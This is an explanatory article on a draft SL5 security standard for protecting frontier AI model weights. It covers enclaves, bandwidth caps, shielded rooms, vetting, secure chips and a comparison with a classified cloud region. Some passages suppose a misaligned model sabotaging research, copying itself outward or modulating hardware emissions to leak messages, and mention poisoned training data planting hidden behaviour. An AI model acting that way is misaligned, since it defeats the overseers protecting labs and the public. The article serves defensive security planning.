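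The Task Force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data center operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, the Anthropic security executive who answered Habryka, as well as OpenAI's security chief and Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, but note that these acknowledgments do not imply endorsement. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists an update of June 4, 2026, but the standard is still at version 0.1.

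The draft is intentionally limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It lists them as additions to NIST's catalog of security controls. A full SL5 standard would also include most of the controls in existing high-security rulebooks.

### A lab that works mainly for itself

The draft assumes the attacker in RAND's definition of SL5, a highly capable state carrying out a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a lab that has almost automated its own AI research. They expect such a lab's models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers.

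If their forecast is right, an air gap becomes much more practical, because a lab could keep its best model inside and still get most of the benefit. But a lab that still needed revenue from customers would have to keep some models outside. In the talk *Security* the year before, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running models to answer requests at SL5 at all.

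The lab decides which models need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models." It also protects three other things:

- Research ideas and software that could help a competitor build a similar model.
- Data entering the system, which an attacker could use to plant hidden behavior in a model.
- The model's answers, which an attacker could use to train an imitation.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat models as possible insiders, since a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. Many defenses against spies would also work against such a model, but the draft doesn't yet include any designed specifically for this threat.

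### Enclaves inside the air gap

The lab's outer network, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several of the lab's own buildings, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

This network contains "weight enclaves," which are separate networks for the machines that hold and run covered models. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly.

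Only approved software may run in an enclave. The lab tests each program and signs it with a secret key, and the accelerators refuse any program without a valid signature. Engineers cannot write code interactively there, so they can't type a command to see what happens. Under these rules, an experiment on a covered model would go roughly as follows:

1. A researcher in a secure office logs in to the outer network and writes the code.
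2. The researcher tries it on a less sensitive model outside the enclave.
3. The lab tests the finished code and signs it.
4. The accelerators in the enclave check the signature and run the code.
5. The results return to the outer network over a deliberately slow link.

If the code fails at step 4, the researcher has to correct it and get it signed again. If testing and signing took a day and a difficult bug needed five attempts, the repair would take a working week, whereas an engineer with direct access might finish in an afternoon.

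Thiergart and colleagues limit this slowdown by allowing more freedom in the outer network, where AI models can write and run experiments without full human review on confined machines with few privileges. The slow procedure applies mainly to code that needs access to the weights.

### The cap on outgoing data

A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave, even if an attacker has taken over the enclave's software undetected. Like the limits that RAND's experts argued over, this one relies on the weights being large. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts them at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

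Thiergart and colleagues do not set a number for the cap. Each lab would choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. For example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the cap is 1 megabit per second, copying them out would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The table shows how the time changes with the cap. It also includes a file a quarter of the size, because a thief may not need an exact copy. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits, the thief could round it to 4 bits and the model would still work, though probably less well. The last column assumes four bytes per token.

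| Cap (invented) | Time to take 2 terabytes | Time to take 0.5 terabytes | Text that can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 31 million tokens per second |

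Even the lowest cap, 31,000 tokens per second, would let about 310 AI agents each send out 100 tokens per second continuously. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan that weaker models can carry out. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs. Otherwise, the lab would need a different defense.

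However, 185 days is not long for an attacker who can spend several years on one operation. An attacker who controls three enclaves holding the same weights could take a third from each and finish in 62 days. The cap therefore has to give the lab enough time to discover the theft, and the draft combines it with traffic monitoring. If monitoring limited the thief to a tenth of a 1-megabit link, copying the full file from one enclave would take about five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

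The bandwidth cap is much less useful for protecting research secrets and a model's answers. Thiergart noted in her talk that a valuable secret might be only a few lines of code, which could be sent out in a fraction of a second. A 1-megabit-per-second link could carry about 2.7 billion tokens of a model's answers a day, more than enough to train an imitation of the model. The outer air gap has to protect both the secrets and the answers, because they are also needed outside the enclave.

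### Buildings and people

The draft requires all equipment on the SL5 Network to be in "Red Zones," which are rooms that follow a selection of ICD 705's construction rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and people enter one at a time through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed. Which rules apply depends on the threat, since a lab worried about sabotage and stolen ideas may need more of them than one worried only about stolen weights.

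The rooms need shielding against leaking radio signals, and the racks of machines in the enclaves need their own. The specification for the racks is 100 decibels, which lets through only one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues worry about eavesdroppers outside and about the possibility that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to send a message. They haven't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

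The draft is stricter about cables than normal SCIF rules, which require a physically protected line only for unencrypted traffic leaving the secure area. For a weight enclave, the draft requires one for encrypted traffic as well.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels based on what they can access. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the highest level, the custodians of the weights, must also follow restrictions after they leave.

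At least two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so neither can act alone.

These rules could be hard to follow. Everyone who uses the SL5 Network must do so from a Red Zone, including researchers in a city office, but only people at the highest level may enter one without an escort. Suppose 60 of a lab's 300 researchers are at the highest level. If each can watch four colleagues at a time, all 60 would have to spend the whole day escorting the other 240. The lab could promote more researchers to the highest level, but that would undermine the purpose of keeping the group of custodians small.

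### Chips and training data

The draft requires accelerators that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. The accelerator, not the main processor, must control which parts of its memory the rest of the computer can read. It must also encrypt the data it sends to other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that current commercial chips do not meet all of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, still depend on a protected environment in the main processor for some of their security. A lab can't add the missing features to a finished chip, so it has to persuade the manufacturer years in advance to include them.

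Signed code is also vulnerable to what the draft calls a composition attack. Each approved operation may be harmless on its own, but an attacker who controls the host computer could run several in an order that leaks the weights. The accelerator could prevent this by checking the order, or the lab could combine operations into larger programs that it has checked as a whole. Neither method is ready for all the work a lab does.

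An attacker could also attack through training data, by publishing documents that cause a model trained on them to misbehave later. The draft therefore requires the lab to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automatic screening approves it. People review at least a sample of what the system flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best existing detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A government region would not solve this problem either.

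### How a classified region compares

The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes IL6 as a starting point for SL5, which differs in some choices and adds controls, so IL6 approval alone does not make a region SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to publish a detailed comparison of the two in a later version.

The table below compares the main requirements with AWS's Secret Region. "Not publicly known" means AWS may already meet the requirement, but a lab would have to ask.

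| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Who would meet it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the internet | Region | AWS already provides this isolation |
| No connection to other organizations' networks | Neither | Other tenants connect from their own classified networks |
| Only signed code near the weights | Left to the lab | The lab can control its own programs, but not AWS's software |
| Hardware cap on data leaving the enclave | Probably neither | AWS bars customers' hardware from its data centers |
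| A guarded building for sensitive work | Region | IL6 requires facilities approved for classified work, though not necessarily every ICD 705 measure |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Not publicly known | AWS does not describe its shielding |
| Two people present in machine rooms | Not publicly known | AWS does not describe how it guards its sites |
| Two people to approve operations on weights | Left to the lab | This covers the lab's employees, but not AWS's administrators |
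| Vetted staff | Region, for AWS's employees | The government also has to clear the lab's own users |
| Accelerators that resist their host and physical attacks | Neither | Current commercial chips fall short |
| Inspection of new hardware | Not publicly known | AWS selects and installs the machines, so the lab cannot inspect them first |
| Screening of training data | Left to the lab | Ordinary virus scans do not detect harmful training examples |

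A lab might try to get around the fourth row by capping its private line to AWS. The cap would limit what the lab's own employees could take out through its office, but it would not limit an AWS administrator, who works on the other side of the cap, or an intruder using another tenant's connection.

Some of these gaps exist because many organizations share a classified region, and AWS cannot remove their connections for one tenant, whereas a lab that owns its whole network can remove such connections from its own network.

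Documents and weights also need different protection. An analyst has to read a secret document to use it, and could memorize or photograph a page, so the government concentrates on who may read what. A researcher can use a model without seeing its weights, so a lab can lock the weights in a small enclave and limit how fast data leaves it. That limit would do little to protect a classified report, which is usually small enough to get through in seconds.

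A government region is still stronger in some respects. Its cleared staff have passed government investigations, and an outside official has to approve the system. Under the SL5 draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. One problem is that this officer might have to delay a training run that the rest of the company was waiting for.

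### Can a lab vet its own staff?

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. A company can ask applicants for the same information the government does, but it can check the answers only against sources it can legally use, which normally exclude intelligence files on contacts with foreign spies. State laws may also limit how closely it can monitor staff, and the draft names California and Illinois as possible difficulties.

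Government clearances would give the lab better information, but Thiergart argued in her talk that they are too slow for the AI industry. She also said that labs employ many foreign citizens they can't replace, and that strict limits on sharing information would reduce productivity too much. She informally estimated that about 70% of xAI's technical staff might be East Asian. She didn't give a source, and the figure mixes ethnicity with citizenship, so it is weak evidence for how many people could not get a clearance.

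The draft suggests several ways the government could help, including sharing information with labs, arranging classified contracts or passing a new law. A classified contract could also give a lab access to encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency and to the government's program of trusted chip suppliers. A lab might therefore want government work even if it never rented a government region. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that the government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

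### Training across several sites

The largest training runs may need more power than one site can supply, so a lab could divide the work between several data centers. The SL5 draft requires each enclave to be in one building and any transfer too large for the cap to travel on encrypted disks.

A courier who takes ten hours to deliver 2 terabytes on disks moves an average of about 444 megabits per second, far more than the cap in the earlier example. But the other site receives nothing until the courier arrives, while the accelerators in a normal training run exchange results constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention one method that might tolerate the delay, though they call it speculative. Each site would train separately by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the sites would combine their results once a day.

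The limit could be relaxed if long-distance lines were safe enough, and the Task Force has asked for evidence on this. It isn't sure that several encryption devices in a row would stop a state from reading or interfering with the traffic. If they wouldn't, a lab that needs SL5 may have to fit its whole training run into one very large building or group of secure rooms at a single site. Choosing the site and its power supply would then be one of the lab's earliest decisions.

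### Would the switch halt frontier training?

In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2026 security policy, one participant suggested that a lab could do its most advanced research on the kind of protected servers that already run Claude for the government. Another replied that this was not yet feasible, because restricting the weights to servers that could withstand an attack by a state would require new infrastructure. They said building it would halt the company's frontier training for months, if not years.

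The objection is strongest if a lab starts to build only after it has a dangerous model. Its existing data centers would lack the right rooms, and its chips might lack the right features, so it would have to keep training in an unsafe building or stop until a safe one was ready.

The Task Force proposes preparing the slow parts now, because labs cannot add them "on short notice." A lab could build the secure site while training continued elsewhere, then move when it needed to. The goal is for labs to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to do so. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a standard for a lower level, contains 262 controls that labs could introduce gradually within six to 12 months, mostly without the years of construction and chip design that SL5 needs.

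Early preparation would reduce the delay from construction, but work would still be slower afterwards. Researchers would have to get their code signed, wait for outside data to pass screening and travel to a secure room. The Task Force hasn't shown that a frontier training run could keep its normal pace under these conditions, or specified whether training could continue during the six-month switch.

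Time is also short. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the first year of their own target for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably not be ready before AI can automate research. In 2025, Thiergart said the effort was already about three years late but thought it could still succeed.

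Thiergart and colleagues do not publish a cost estimate. A lab would need figures for at least the following:

- The secure buildings and shielded racks, on top of the price of an ordinary data center.
- The security features that chip manufacturers would have to design.
- Vetting, guards and escorts for every shift.
- Any accelerators that stand idle before the lab moves in.
- The research time lost to the new rules.

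Lost research time may be the hardest effect of the SL5 rules to estimate from outside a lab. If the rules made researchers 20% less productive, a 12-month project would take 15 months. A lab could estimate the slowdown cheaply before paying for the building by having one team work under the rules in an ordinary office for a few weeks.
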